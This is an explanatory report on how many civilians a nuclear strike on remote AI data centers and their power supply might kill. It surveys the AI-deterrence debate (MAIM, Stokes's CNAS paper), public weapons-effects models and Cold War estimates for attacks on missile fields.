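# Civilian casualties from nuclear strikes on AI data centers and their power supply

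## Why are nuclear strikes on AI data centers discussed?

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process information for people elsewhere. In the 2020s technology companies began to build much larger ones for artificial intelligence (AI), and some strategists now treat these sites as possible targets in a conflict between major powers, above all the United States and China. They write almost entirely about sabotage, hacking and ordinary bombs, and discuss nuclear weapons as something that might follow if such an attack escalated. Some also advise building the sites far from cities, which raises the question of how many civilians a nuclear strike on one would kill. Nobody seems to have published an estimate.

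### AI campuses and their power

An AI campus is a group of neighboring data-center buildings, with their power equipment, where a company trains or runs AI models. To train a model, many chips work together for weeks or months on a single calculation, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. The company can then run the model to answer users' requests. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point, says a training cluster has more than 100,000 of them.

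An ordinary data center draws as much electricity as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes, according to the institute. A single AI training run could take up to a gigawatt (a billion watts), which is enough for a city and roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A facility that only runs finished models needs about half as much power as one that trains them. By a rough calculation, a gigawatt would supply a little over 800,000 American homes, each using about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.2 kilowatts on average. A load of that size needs its own substations and high-voltage lines, and sometimes its own power plant. Some of that equipment may also serve nearby residents who have nothing to do with AI.

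### Why a rival's lead might look dangerous

Two terms recur in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a military and economic advantage that no one could counter. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, including states that had no part in building it. Fear of either outcome would give a state that expected to come second a motive to stop the project before it was finished.

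The fear is more acute for nuclear powers, because a rival's AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe the race to AGI as a new kind of conflict between the United States and China. They ask whether it will end the deterrence that kept the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, when each knew that the other would destroy it in response to an attack. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani calls this ability to retaliate, known as "second-strike capability", the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. A government that thought a rival's AI might take away its second-strike capability would feel pressure to act before that happened.

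Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state that had AGI would still need to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and he expects this would sometimes fail. He also doubts that China is racing toward AGI in the way Americans imagine. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley.

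An attack, though, depends on what leaders believe, and they may have little evidence. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when no one can tell how close anyone is to building it and the risk of miscalculation grows.

### Deterrence by sabotage

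The best-known proposal for managing that period is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM more as a description of the current situation than as a plan. It argues that the great powers can already threaten one another's AI projects because sabotaging them is relatively easy.

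They set out the means as a ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data center or on the power plants near it.
4. Physical ("kinetic") attacks on the data centers themselves.

States could go beyond the fourth rung to broader hostilities, either by climbing the escalation ladders they already have or by threatening things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks are likely unnecessary. Their plan is a form of deterrence, so it depends on a threat they would rather nobody carried out. A government that believes the threat will hold back, and its rivals will never have to act.

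Delaney restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and names two kinds of target for physical strikes: the computers and the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Including energy infrastructure matters a good deal for civilians. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues to a general audience that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation, and should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs. The "nuclear" in that title is an analogy, as the article compares AI chips to uranium and calls for similar controls on them.

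The same chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* also gives advice on where to build data centers, as one of several measures to keep the contest from escalating into war. Another measure is for rivals to make the steps of escalation clear to each other, so that neither mistakes a small step for a large one. A third is inspection, which would help states tell a dangerous project from a data center that merely serves consumers. The advice on location follows a Cold War precedent. The major powers put missile silos and command posts far from big cities, a principle the chapter calls city avoidance. The chapter likewise recommends building large AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on one would spare cities. The rest of this report calls that advice remote siting.

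The analogy is loose, because in Cold War strategy city avoidance was at least as much a rule for the attacker as for the builder. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed in 1962 that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at Soviet forces and not at the Soviet population. Empty land around a target gives an attacker the chance to spare civilians, but the attacker may not take it. A few miles of open country provide nearly all the protection civilians need from a conventional bomb, but may not provide enough against a nuclear weapon. The missile fields are a useful test of this, because American officials and scientists later estimated how many people an attack on them would kill.

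### The CNAS paper and the reaction to it

Stokes's paper, published on August 27, 2026, brought the subject to a wider public. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and does not predict when it will arrive. He follows the United States and China through four phases, in which both pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, only one has it, and both have it. He ends with nine recommendations. In one, he asks policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to halt a Chinese AGI project. He also wants Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

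The paper's summary and introduction do not mention bombing, but the press coverage discussed it at length. The South China Morning Post reported that Stokes had listed military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system among the extreme actions to consider, possibly before the system existed. The Star reprinted the story as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quoted Stokes as saying, "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." He also quoted Stokes's warning that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries had never crossed.

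Wilkins credits those lines to the paper, but he runs them together with words that the South China Morning Post reported from an online event on September 3, so the remarks on bombing may come from the event. According to the Post, Stokes said there that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, which is a call to prepare rather than to strike. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. He was less worried about cyberattacks to sabotage AGI, which, in a passage Wilkins quotes, "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

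Most accounts repeated an objection from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. He said that any strike on Chinese data centers would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers", and that attacking a data center over how China might or might not use it in the future would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes shares the first concern. The second is harder for him to answer because he accepts that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case a president could not learn from any exercise that the time to act had come.

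Chinese-language commentary took up Hartung's phrase. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose title opens with "utterly reckless", accused Stokes of turning a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. The article concedes that a think-tank report is not government policy, but argues that airing the idea still poisons the atmosphere. By then, Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, as The Intercept (2026) reported.

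### Where nuclear weapons come in

The MAIM proposal and Stokes's paper discuss using cyberattack, sabotage and conventional force against data centers. Neither recommends a nuclear strike. Nuclear use appears in this literature as an escalation scenario, and the people who raise it describe it rather differently.

In Hartung's version, which is the plainest, a conventional strike starts a war between two nuclear-armed sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to stop large training runs. He, too, treats a nuclear exchange as a risk of enforcement rather than a way to carry it out.

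A guest in Rodriguez's interview said more generally that threatening the vital interests of a nuclear-armed state risks nuclear escalation, however weak that state is otherwise. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States can pressure Russia only so far, because Russia can always threaten moves that raise the nuclear risk over issues it cares about enough. A nuclear-armed government that regarded its leading AI project as vital could respond to an attack on it with similar threats.

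A nuclear strike on an AI campus seems possible in two scenarios. In a war that had already turned nuclear, planners might add campuses and their power plants to a list of economic and military targets, much as Cold War planners listed refineries. Or a government whose less extreme measures had failed might convince itself that one nuclear strike on a remote site was a tolerable last resort. The second scenario is speculative, and it is also the one in which a site's remoteness matters most.

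### The premise

Someone who combines the siting advice with the worry about escalation might conclude that even a nuclear strike on remote AI campuses could be restrained, because few civilians would die and the country under attack might therefore hold back in its reply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not make this claim, which extends their advice to a weapon they were not writing about. It should be tested because a leader who believed it would find a strike easier to order, and a great many people could die if it is false.

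There appears to be no published casualty estimate for a nuclear attack on AI campuses. The closest evidence comes from studies of "limited" nuclear attacks on other targets. Public data on the campuses and the people around them allow rough calculations of what those studies don't cover.

Civilian casualties would depend heavily on how many people live nearby. A data center campus described as "remote" can be well outside a large city and still be next to a town, because it needs workers, roads and transmission lines, which tend to be where people live.

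Fallout, the radioactive particles that settle downwind of an explosion, can also kill people who live far from the target, well beyond the reach of blast and fire. The company that chose the site can't control how much fallout lands nearby, which depends largely on whether the fireball touches the ground, or where it lands, which depends on the weather that day.

A strike on a campus could also destroy power plants and lines that supply homes, hospitals and waterworks. If one of those plants is a nuclear reactor, the damaged reactor could also release radioactive material. Deaths from lost power would come later than the other deaths and could occur far from the campus.

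A state that wanted to halt a rival's AI program, not merely damage it, would probably have to strike several sites, so the casualties at one site would be only part of the total.

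## How does a nuclear explosion kill people, and how are the deaths estimated?

A nuclear explosion can kill people through blast, through heat and the fires it starts, through radiation released in the first minute, and through fallout. The number of deaths depends partly on the weapon's yield, the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions). The bomb of about 15 kilotons that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 killed an estimated 68,000 of the city's 250,000 people and injured 76,000, according to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005). Three days later, a 21-kiloton bomb killed about 38,000 of the 170,000 people in Nagasaki. Other counts are higher, and the bombs destroyed many of the hospital and population records needed to determine the true number (Frankel, Scouras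 and Ullrich, *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, 2015).

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of blast and fire deaths at other yields and in other places are therefore extrapolated from those two cities, mostly from Hiroshima.

### Blast

The explosion drives a wave of compressed air outward. Overpressure is how far the pressure in that wave exceeds the normal level, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). The figures in this field come largely from *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science. The pressure itself kills few people, because a human body can survive about 30 psi, while houses collapse at around 5 psi. Most blast victims die under collapsing buildings, or because the wind throws them against something or throws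 something at them.

Four miles (about 6.5 km) from a 1-megaton explosion in the air, the overpressure is about 5 psi and the wind blows at about 160 miles an hour. The blast wave arrives after 16 seconds (Postol 1986, *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*). It lasts nearly 3 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for a wave of the same pressure from an ordinary bomb, so it both knocks a house over and crushes it. Even so, OTA assumed that more than half the people whose houses fell on them would survive. The rest die at once, or over the next hours and days if nobody digs them out or treats them.

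The reach of blast grows slowly with yield. Blast energy fills the volume around the explosion, and the radius of a sphere grows as the cube root of its volume, so the distance at which a given overpressure occurs follows the same rule:

new distance = old distance × (new yield ÷ old yield)^(1/3)

Eight times the yield doubles the distance and covers four times the area. A thousand times the yield multiplies the distance by only ten.

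### Heat and fire

About 35 percent of the energy leaves as a flash of light and heat, which arrives well before the blast. On a clear day, a 1-megaton explosion can cause third-degree burns up to 8 km away and second-degree burns up to 10 km away. Third-degree burns over a quarter of the body will probably kill someone who does not get specialized care quickly. OTA thought that the entire United States could treat 1,000 or 2,000 severe burn cases, and that one weapon could produce more than 10,000. Many burn victims would therefore die over the following days and weeks.

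A wall or even a shadow gives good protection from the flash, so burn deaths are very hard to predict. OTA's estimates for a 1-megaton explosion in Detroit range from 1,000 to 190,000 burn deaths, depending on how clear the air is and how many people are outdoors.

Heat spreads over the surface of a growing sphere instead of filling its volume, so its reach would grow as the square root of the yield if the air absorbed none of it. Compared with the Hiroshima bomb, a 1-megaton explosion has about 4 times the blast reach and, in perfectly clear air, about 8 times the heat reach. Postol calculates that places in Hiroshima where the overpressure was 5 psi received 12 to 13 calories of heat per square centimeter. At the 5-psi distance from a 1-megaton explosion, the figure would be about 45 calories, enough to set fire to almost any household material facing the fireball.

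The flash sets fire to curtains, bedding and paper. The blast then blows out some of these fires and starts others by breaking gas lines, stoves and wiring. If enough fires burn at once, they can merge into a mass fire. Hot air rises from the whole burning area and draws in air from the edges, and the resulting wind fans the flames. At Hiroshima the mass fire took about 20 minutes to form, and it burned almost everything within 2 km of ground zero.

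People inside a mass fire die within minutes or hours from heat, carbon monoxide or smoke. Ordinary shelters may not save them. In the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943, carbon monoxide seeped into basements and killed people who had escaped the flames, and for two days the rubble was too hot for rescuers to enter the main area. The number of deaths also depends on how fast the fire develops. Postol notes that the American incendiary raid on Tokyo in March 1945 burned nearly four times as much ground as the Hiroshima fire but killed roughly the same number of people. He suggests that more people escaped in Tokyo because the fire grew more slowly and the streets were mostly clear. A nuclear explosion starts its fires all at once and fills the streets with debris.

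### Initial radiation

In the first minute the explosion also gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which damage living cells. Researchers measure doses in rads, a unit of absorbed energy, or rems, a unit of biological harm. The two are about equal for this purpose. A dose of 450 rads received over a few days kills about half the people exposed, usually within weeks. At 200 rads people become seriously ill, but most recover.

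Air absorbs this radiation so strongly that a larger yield extends its reach very little. The National Research Council considers it an important cause of casualties only below about 10 kilotons. For a 1-megaton explosion on the ground, OTA puts the lethal range for unprotected people at 2.7 km. Half a kilometer farther out, the dose falls to about 50 rads, which causes no immediate symptoms. Blast would kill nearly everyone within the lethal range before the radiation could.

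Smaller doses of radiation can still kill people who are already injured. Animal experiments suggest that more than about 100 rads would make it harder for a burn victim to recover. Casualty studies usually count only the effect most likely to kill at each distance, so they leave out people who die from two injuries together but would have survived either one alone.

### Air bursts, ground bursts and fallout

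In an air burst, the bomb explodes high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground. The radioactive debris rises into the upper atmosphere and comes down thinly over months or years. In a ground burst, the bomb explodes at or near the surface. A 1-megaton ground burst digs a crater about 300 meters wide and 60 meters deep and draws much of the soil into the fireball. The soil mixes with the radioactive debris to form particles of local fallout, many of which settle within a day.

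An air burst spreads moderate pressures over a wider area than a ground burst of the same yield, so it usually kills more people by blast and fire. A ground burst produces higher pressures close to the explosion, and its fallout threatens people much farther away. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were both air bursts, so they offer little evidence on deaths from heavy local fallout.

Fallout kills mainly through gamma rays from particles lying on the ground. The dose builds up over hours and days, radiation sickness kills over the following weeks, and cancers appear years later. The amount of radioactive material is roughly proportional to the part of the yield that comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. By OTA's figures, the radiation falls to a tenth of its early strength after 7 hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks, so staying in a good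 shelter for the first two days prevents far more exposure than staying there for any later two days.

### Adding up the rings

To estimate deaths from blast, researchers draw circles around the explosion at chosen overpressures. They count the people in each ring, multiply by the chance of death there, and add the results:

deaths = (people in ring 1 × chance of death in ring 1) + (people in ring 2 × chance of death in ring 2) + …

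OTA did this for a 1-megaton ground burst in Detroit at night, without counting fallout deaths.

| Distance | Overpressure | People | Deaths | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.7 km | over 12 psi | 70,000 | 70,000 | 100% |
| 2.7 to 4.3 km | 5 to 12 psi | 250,000 | 130,000 | 52% |
| 4.3 to 7.6 km | 2 to 5 psi | 400,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| 7.6 to 11.9 km | 1 to 2 psi | 600,000 | 0 | 0% |

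The total is 220,000 dead and more than 400,000 injured. Most of the deaths are in the second ring because it has far more residents than the first, although only about half of them die.

If nobody lives near the center, the inner rings add almost nothing to the total, which depends on whether an outer ring reaches a town. Yield then matters a great deal. The National Research Council reported calculations of casualties, including those from fallout, for weapons exploding at or just below the surface. Raising the yield tenfold roughly doubled the casualties for a target in a city of about 3 million. For two remote targets, one 13 km from a small town and the other 20 km, the same increase multiplied casualties by 6 to 10, largely because the bigger explosions reached people whom the smaller ones did not.

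### Two models of blast and fire

The choice of death rates can affect an estimate as much as the number of people in the area. Nearly all US government estimates used what *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel, 1986) calls the overpressure model. It assumes that a given overpressure kills the same share of people as it did at Hiroshima. The overpressure at Hiroshima was 5 psi at 1.5 km from the center, and about 30 percent of people at that distance died. A 1-megaton air burst produces 5 psi at about 6.5 km, so the model predicts that about 30 percent of people there would die.

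These rates include deaths from burns, because the Hiroshima figures cover deaths from all causes. Blast injuries and burns fell off with distance in much the same way, and the cause of a particular death was usually unknown. The rates are less reliable for larger weapons. Where the blast pressure is the same, a 1-megaton weapon delivers over three times as much heat as the Hiroshima bomb did, and people caught in its fires would have to run several times as far to escape.

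Postol argued that deaths from a large weapon would depend mainly on the area of the mass fire. Daugherty and colleagues, who worked at Princeton, turned this into a rule:

- Everyone dies from the center out to 2 km short of the fire's edge, because they cannot escape before the fires merge.
- In the last 2 km, half die and a third suffer severe injuries, roughly the average for the burned area of Hiroshima.
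- Beyond the edge, the Hiroshima rates for overpressure apply.

For a 1-megaton air burst, they tried fire radii of 8, 12 and 15 km. At 8 km, the overpressure matches that at the edge of the Hiroshima fire. The larger radii allow for longer-lasting winds and the greater reach of heat. An earlier estimate by Brode and Small ranged from 4 to 14 km, but the low end was for exceptionally strong concrete buildings.

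For 1-megaton air bursts, the mass-fire model predicts 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the overpressure model. It also predicts fewer injured survivors, because the fire kills many people whom the blast only injured. Postol compared the two models for one such air burst over each of the 100 largest American urban areas. The overpressure model predicted 14 to 15 million deaths, and the mass-fire model predicted 36 to 56 million.

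The assumption that nobody escapes from the inner zone is severe, and Postol tested a milder one. If the fires killed only people whom the blast had already injured, and everyone else got out, there would still be 27 to 33 million deaths, about twice the standard figure. His case for higher numbers therefore depends on a mass fire forming and on its size, but not on everyone in the fire dying.

### A worked example

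As an example of the rule, a 1-megaton explosion has about 67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The cube root of 67 is about 4.1, so Hiroshima's fire radius of 2 km becomes roughly 8 km. Everyone within 6 km dies, an area of 113 square km. Half the people between 6 and 8 km also die, and since that ring covers 88 square km, this is equivalent to everyone on 44 square km. The deaths therefore equal the whole population of about 157 square km.

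With a 12 km radius, the inner circle covers 314 square km and the outer ring 138, which gives the equivalent of 383 square km. The extra 4 km multiplies the deaths by almost two and a half.

The same method works for the overpressure model, using OTA's figures for a 1-megaton air burst. If everyone dies within the 10-psi circle (radius 4.8 km), half die between there and 5 psi (7 km), and 5 percent die between there and 2 psi (about 12 km), the deaths equal the population of about 128 square km. All the numbers in this table are rough calculations that assume a 1-megaton air burst over an evenly spread population. The two mass-fire rows leave out deaths beyond the fire's edge.

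| Model | 10 people per square km | 100 people per square km | 1,000 people per square km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpressure | 1,300 | 13,000 | 128,000 |
| Mass fire, 8 km radius | 1,600 | 16,000 | 157,000 |
| Mass fire, 12 km radius | 3,800 | 38,000 | 383,000 |

Moving the site from thinly settled country to a suburb changes the estimated number of deaths by a factor of a hundred, compared with at most a factor of three from changing the model. This effect of population density is the reason for remote siting. But populations are not evenly spread, and most people in a district that averages 10 per square km may live in one town near the site.

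One megaton is also large by present standards. Frankel and colleagues explain that as missiles became more accurate, planners no longer needed very high yields. Postol derives a fire radius of about 4.5 km for 100 kilotons. By the same rule, deaths would equal the population of about 42 square km, or some 420, 4,200 and 42,000 people at the three densities. He warns that the model is less reliable at this yield, because more people would have a chance to walk out of the fire zone.

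### Would a mass fire form outside a city?

Remote AI campuses are in places unlike those where mass fires have happened. OTA reported a view that a firestorm needs at least 8 pounds of fuel per square foot (about 39 kg per square meter). Hamburg had four times that. A typical American suburb had about 10 kg per square meter, and a neighborhood of brick row houses had about 24. OTA thought that fire in Detroit would probably spread slowly and that there would be no firestorm.

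Newer figures make little difference. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives average fuel loads for American cities, including open space, that Bush and colleagues calculated in 1991: 13 kg per square meter in residential areas, 24 in commercial areas and 44 in industrial areas. Only the industrial average exceeds the threshold. Where there is less fuel, the Academies expect a wind-driven line of fire, which people have a better chance of escaping.

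Postol disputes the idea that a sprawling city is safe from mass fire. He relies on calculations by Small, Larson and Brode for a lightly built western American city. They found average air temperatures near or above the boiling point of water, and winds of 35 to 40 miles an hour, comparable to Hamburg's. But the calculations assumed that a mass fire was already burning out to 12 km. They are evidence that such a fire would kill people even where buildings are sparse, but much weaker evidence that it would form.

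Open country has far less to burn than the places either side was discussing. The Academies cite an estimate by Toon and colleagues of about 11 tonnes of fuel for each city resident. If that ratio held elsewhere, an area with 1,000 people per square km would have 11 kg of fuel per square meter, about as much as a suburb. An area with 100 people per square km would have 1.1 kg, and one with 10 people would have 0.11 kg. Fuel per person varies a lot, from about 3 to 38 tonnes in different parts of Washington, D.C., but even at 38 tonnes per person, the two less populated areas would have far less fuel than a suburb. The campus buildings would burn, but they would cover only a small part of the area.

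Vegetation could fuel a fire where buildings are sparse. The National Research Council says that an explosion in a forest is virtually certain to cause fire damage beyond the range of blast damage, whereas fire is less likely to spread between widely spaced suburban houses. Dry grass would also spread fire, though perhaps not the kind that traps everyone inside it.

So the overpressure figures look like the better guide for a campus on open farmland or in a desert. For one beside a town or among trees, the mass-fire figures are a reasonable upper estimate. More precise estimates are probably not available. Frankel and colleagues report that the US military spent years trying to build a reliable tool for predicting nuclear fires and that its efforts "were all judged failures", but they think rough statistical estimates are still possible.

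The estimates here leave out the effect of smoke on the climate, which researchers have studied mainly for wars in which many weapons burn many cities. A few strikes on sparsely built land would produce much less smoke. The National Academies find uncertainty at every step between the explosions and their effects on society.

### Shelter and radiation dose

To estimate fallout deaths, researchers need to know how large a dose people receive and how large a dose kills. A shelter's protection factor is the outdoor dose divided by the dose inside. It is about 2.5 for a wooden house, about 5 for a brick house, and usually 10 to 20 for a basement. Daugherty and colleagues assumed that half the population had a protection factor of 3 and the other half a factor of 10.

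Some supporters of civil defense have claimed protection factors above 100 for improvised shelters. Daugherty and colleagues object that people have to leave their shelters. Someone who spent two days behind a perfect shield and then went outside for only two hours a day would have an effective protection factor of about 20. Most people would also soon consume contaminated food and water.

The LD50 is the radiation dose that kills half of those who receive it. For decades official American estimates put it at 450 rads for people without intensive medical treatment. Cronkite and Bond proposed 350 in 1960, after comparing dogs with Marshall Islanders whom an American nuclear test had accidentally exposed to 175 rads in 1954. Rotblat later estimated 220 from the Hiroshima data, a figure that is possibly lower because many people there had other injuries. Daugherty and colleagues ran their calculations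 at 250, 350 and 450 rads. The lowest value may be appropriate for people who are also injured, cold or hungry.

Suppose the LD50 is 350 rads, the outdoor dose is 1,050 rads, and the population is split about evenly between protection factors of 3 and 10. People with a factor of 3 receive 350 rads, and half of them die. People with a factor of 10 receive 105 rads, and nearly all of them live, so about a quarter of the population dies. If the outdoor dose is 3,500 rads, almost everyone with a factor of 3 dies and so do half of those with a factor of 10, or about three-quarters of the population. If the outdoor dose is below 300 rads, few people indoors would die of radiation sickness. These doses already account for healing, since the model treats 90 percent of radiation damage as repairable and has the body repair about 3 percent of what remains each day.

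### Counting the people

Census data record where people live, so estimates based on them describe an attack at night. In OTA's Detroit example, the census counted about 15,000 people living downtown, but more than 200,000 were there on a working day. A daytime explosion would have killed some 130,000 more people in the center, partly offset by fewer deaths in the suburbs they had left. The gap could also be proportionally large at a remote AI campus, where a census might show almost no residents while hundreds or thousands of technicians, guards and construction workers were on the site.

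Anyone can make a rough estimate with NUKEMAP, a free website that the historian Alex Wellerstein launched in 2012. The user picks a place and a yield, and the site draws the circles and adds up the estimated deaths in each ring. Wellerstein explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about the NUKEMAP* that the site uses the average number of people present over 24 hours, which includes some workers that a census would miss. It takes its death rates from the same OTA overpressure figures, and he says that OTA's basis for them is not entirely clear.

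NUKEMAP can draw a fallout plume, but its death count leaves out fallout and fire. It also does not account for hills or the shelter that one building gives another. Wellerstein calls the mapped effects "back-of-the-envelope" estimates. The population data date from 2011, before companies built the largest AI campuses and their workers arrived.

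## What did studies of attacks on missile bases find?

The American missile fields, many of them on or near the Great Plains, are the closest Cold War counterpart to a remote AI campus. Between 1974 and 1986, several groups estimated how many civilians would die in a Soviet counterforce attack on the missile fields, meaning one aimed at nuclear forces rather than cities or industry. The official estimate grew several hundredfold in sixteen months, mostly because the analysts changed their assumptions about the attack and about shelter.

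### How the official estimate grew

On March 4, 1974, James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary, published an annual report that called for more ways to use nuclear weapons in small numbers. After a large Soviet missile buildup, he wanted the president to have options "other than suicide or surrender" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, 2006). One purpose of these options was to respond to a limited Soviet attack on military targets that caused "relatively few civilian casualties". At a Senate hearing that day, he said this meant 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 casualties. Daugherty and colleagues say he never explained where those numbers came from.

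Several senators doubted them, and Schlesinger returned in September with computer calculations. Pentagon analysts had calculated about 800,000 deaths, assuming that one 1-megaton warhead was used against each of the country's 1,054 silos and that people had extensive shelter and used it. A newspaper account in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, puts total casualties, including radiation sickness, at about 1.5 million. Schlesinger rounded the deaths to a million and added about 500,000 for an attack on bomber bases. He said an all-out attack would kill 95 to 100 million. He concluded that nobody could rule out limited attacks by assuming they would cause massive civilian casualties.

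The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to check the Pentagon's casualty estimates. In February 1975, an OTA panel led by Jerome Wiesner, president of MIT, reported that they were much too low. The panel thought the imagined attack was a poor way to destroy missiles and bombers, so a real one would probably be heavier. It also questioned the assumption that city dwellers knew where their shelters were and would find 30 days of supplies there. It asked the Pentagon to redo the estimates with ground bursts, heavier attacks on bomber bases and more realistic assumptions about shelter, and to state how much of the American force each attack would destroy.

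The Pentagon replied in July 1975. The table below follows a summary printed with *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a hearing by Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production. A "low burst" is an explosion above the silo but close enough to the ground to produce some local fallout. Daugherty and colleagues later assumed it would produce half as much local fallout as a ground burst.

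| Targets | Explosions at each silo | Shelter | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos only | Two low bursts, 550 kilotons each | Not given | Under 4 million |
| Silos only | One low burst and one ground burst, 550 kilotons each | Not given | 5.6 million |
| Silos only | One low burst and one ground burst, 3 megatons each | Not given | 18.3 million |
| Silos only | Two ground bursts, 3 megatons each | Not given | Under 20 million |
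| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | One low burst and one ground burst | Good | 3.2 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two low bursts | Poor | 6.7 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two ground bursts | Very poor | 16.3 million |

The last figure is about 650 times the highest number Schlesinger gave in March 1974, and his number included the injured.

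He may have had a much smaller attack in mind, but such an attack would have achieved little. Sidney Drell, a member of the OTA panel, and Frank von Hippel made this their central argument in *Limited Nuclear War*, published in Scientific American in 1976. By the Pentagon's own figures, the attack estimated to kill 5.6 million people would destroy only 42 percent of the silos. The one estimated to kill 18.3 million would destroy 80 percent and still leave more than 200 missiles, as well as the bombers and the submarines at sea. Drell and von Hippel concluded that an attack with few civilian deaths would be militarily insignificant, and that a low death estimate for an attack no one had reason to launch was misleading.

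### What each assumption did

Burst height mattered because fallout caused most of the deaths. Pentagon calculations showed that fallout from an attack on the silos could kill four times as many people with ground bursts as with air bursts. The difference was smaller in the heaviest attacks. With 3-megaton weapons, replacing the low air burst with a second ground burst increased deaths by less than a tenth, presumably because the first ground burst had already exposed most people in the worst areas to a fatal dose. Raising the yield about five and a half times, from 550 kilotons to 3 megatons, more than tripled the deaths.

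Casualty estimates depended on wind direction and speed. One attack would cause three times as many casualties with typical March winds as with typical June winds, because the March winds would carry more of the fallout over densely populated areas. Drell and von Hippel consider an attack on Whiteman Air Force Base in central Missouri, with two 1-megaton ground bursts on each of its 150 silos. If the wind averaged 20 miles an hour, fallout would kill people indoors as far away as the Illinois-Indiana border. At 60 miles an hour, it would kill people indoors as far away as Virginia. An attacker could choose the month, but OTA warned that winds also vary by the day and the hour, and that nobody could predict them accurately even after the explosions.

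The assumption about shelter covered both the building and how long people could stay in it. The Pentagon assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area and that the other 40 percent would have a protection factor of 3, that of an ordinary house. Halving the protection factors raised estimated deaths by more than 50 percent.

Both groups were supposed to stay put for 30 days. According to Scientific American, if the fallout arrives ten hours after the explosion, 40 percent of the dose is still to come after four days, and 25 percent after 40 days. If the total outdoor dose were 3,000 rads, someone who left a perfect shelter after four days and then lived in a house with a protection factor of 3 would receive about 400 rads, by a rough calculation. Even allowing for the body's repairs, this person would have little margin for going outside.

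Supporters of civil defense thought Americans could learn to use shelters well. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that most of the few people who had used shelters at Hiroshima and Nagasaki survived, even directly under the explosion. He quoted a finding by the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which he had helped direct, that civil defense could cut casualties to a twentieth or less. But the bombs in Japan left little local fallout, so survivors did not need to stay in shelters for weeks. For a long stay, Drell and von Hippel noted, a 1962 government guide called for 25 staff for every 100 people in a shelter, 10 or 12 of them trained. The plan, which the government never carried out, would have meant training about a fifth of the adult population.

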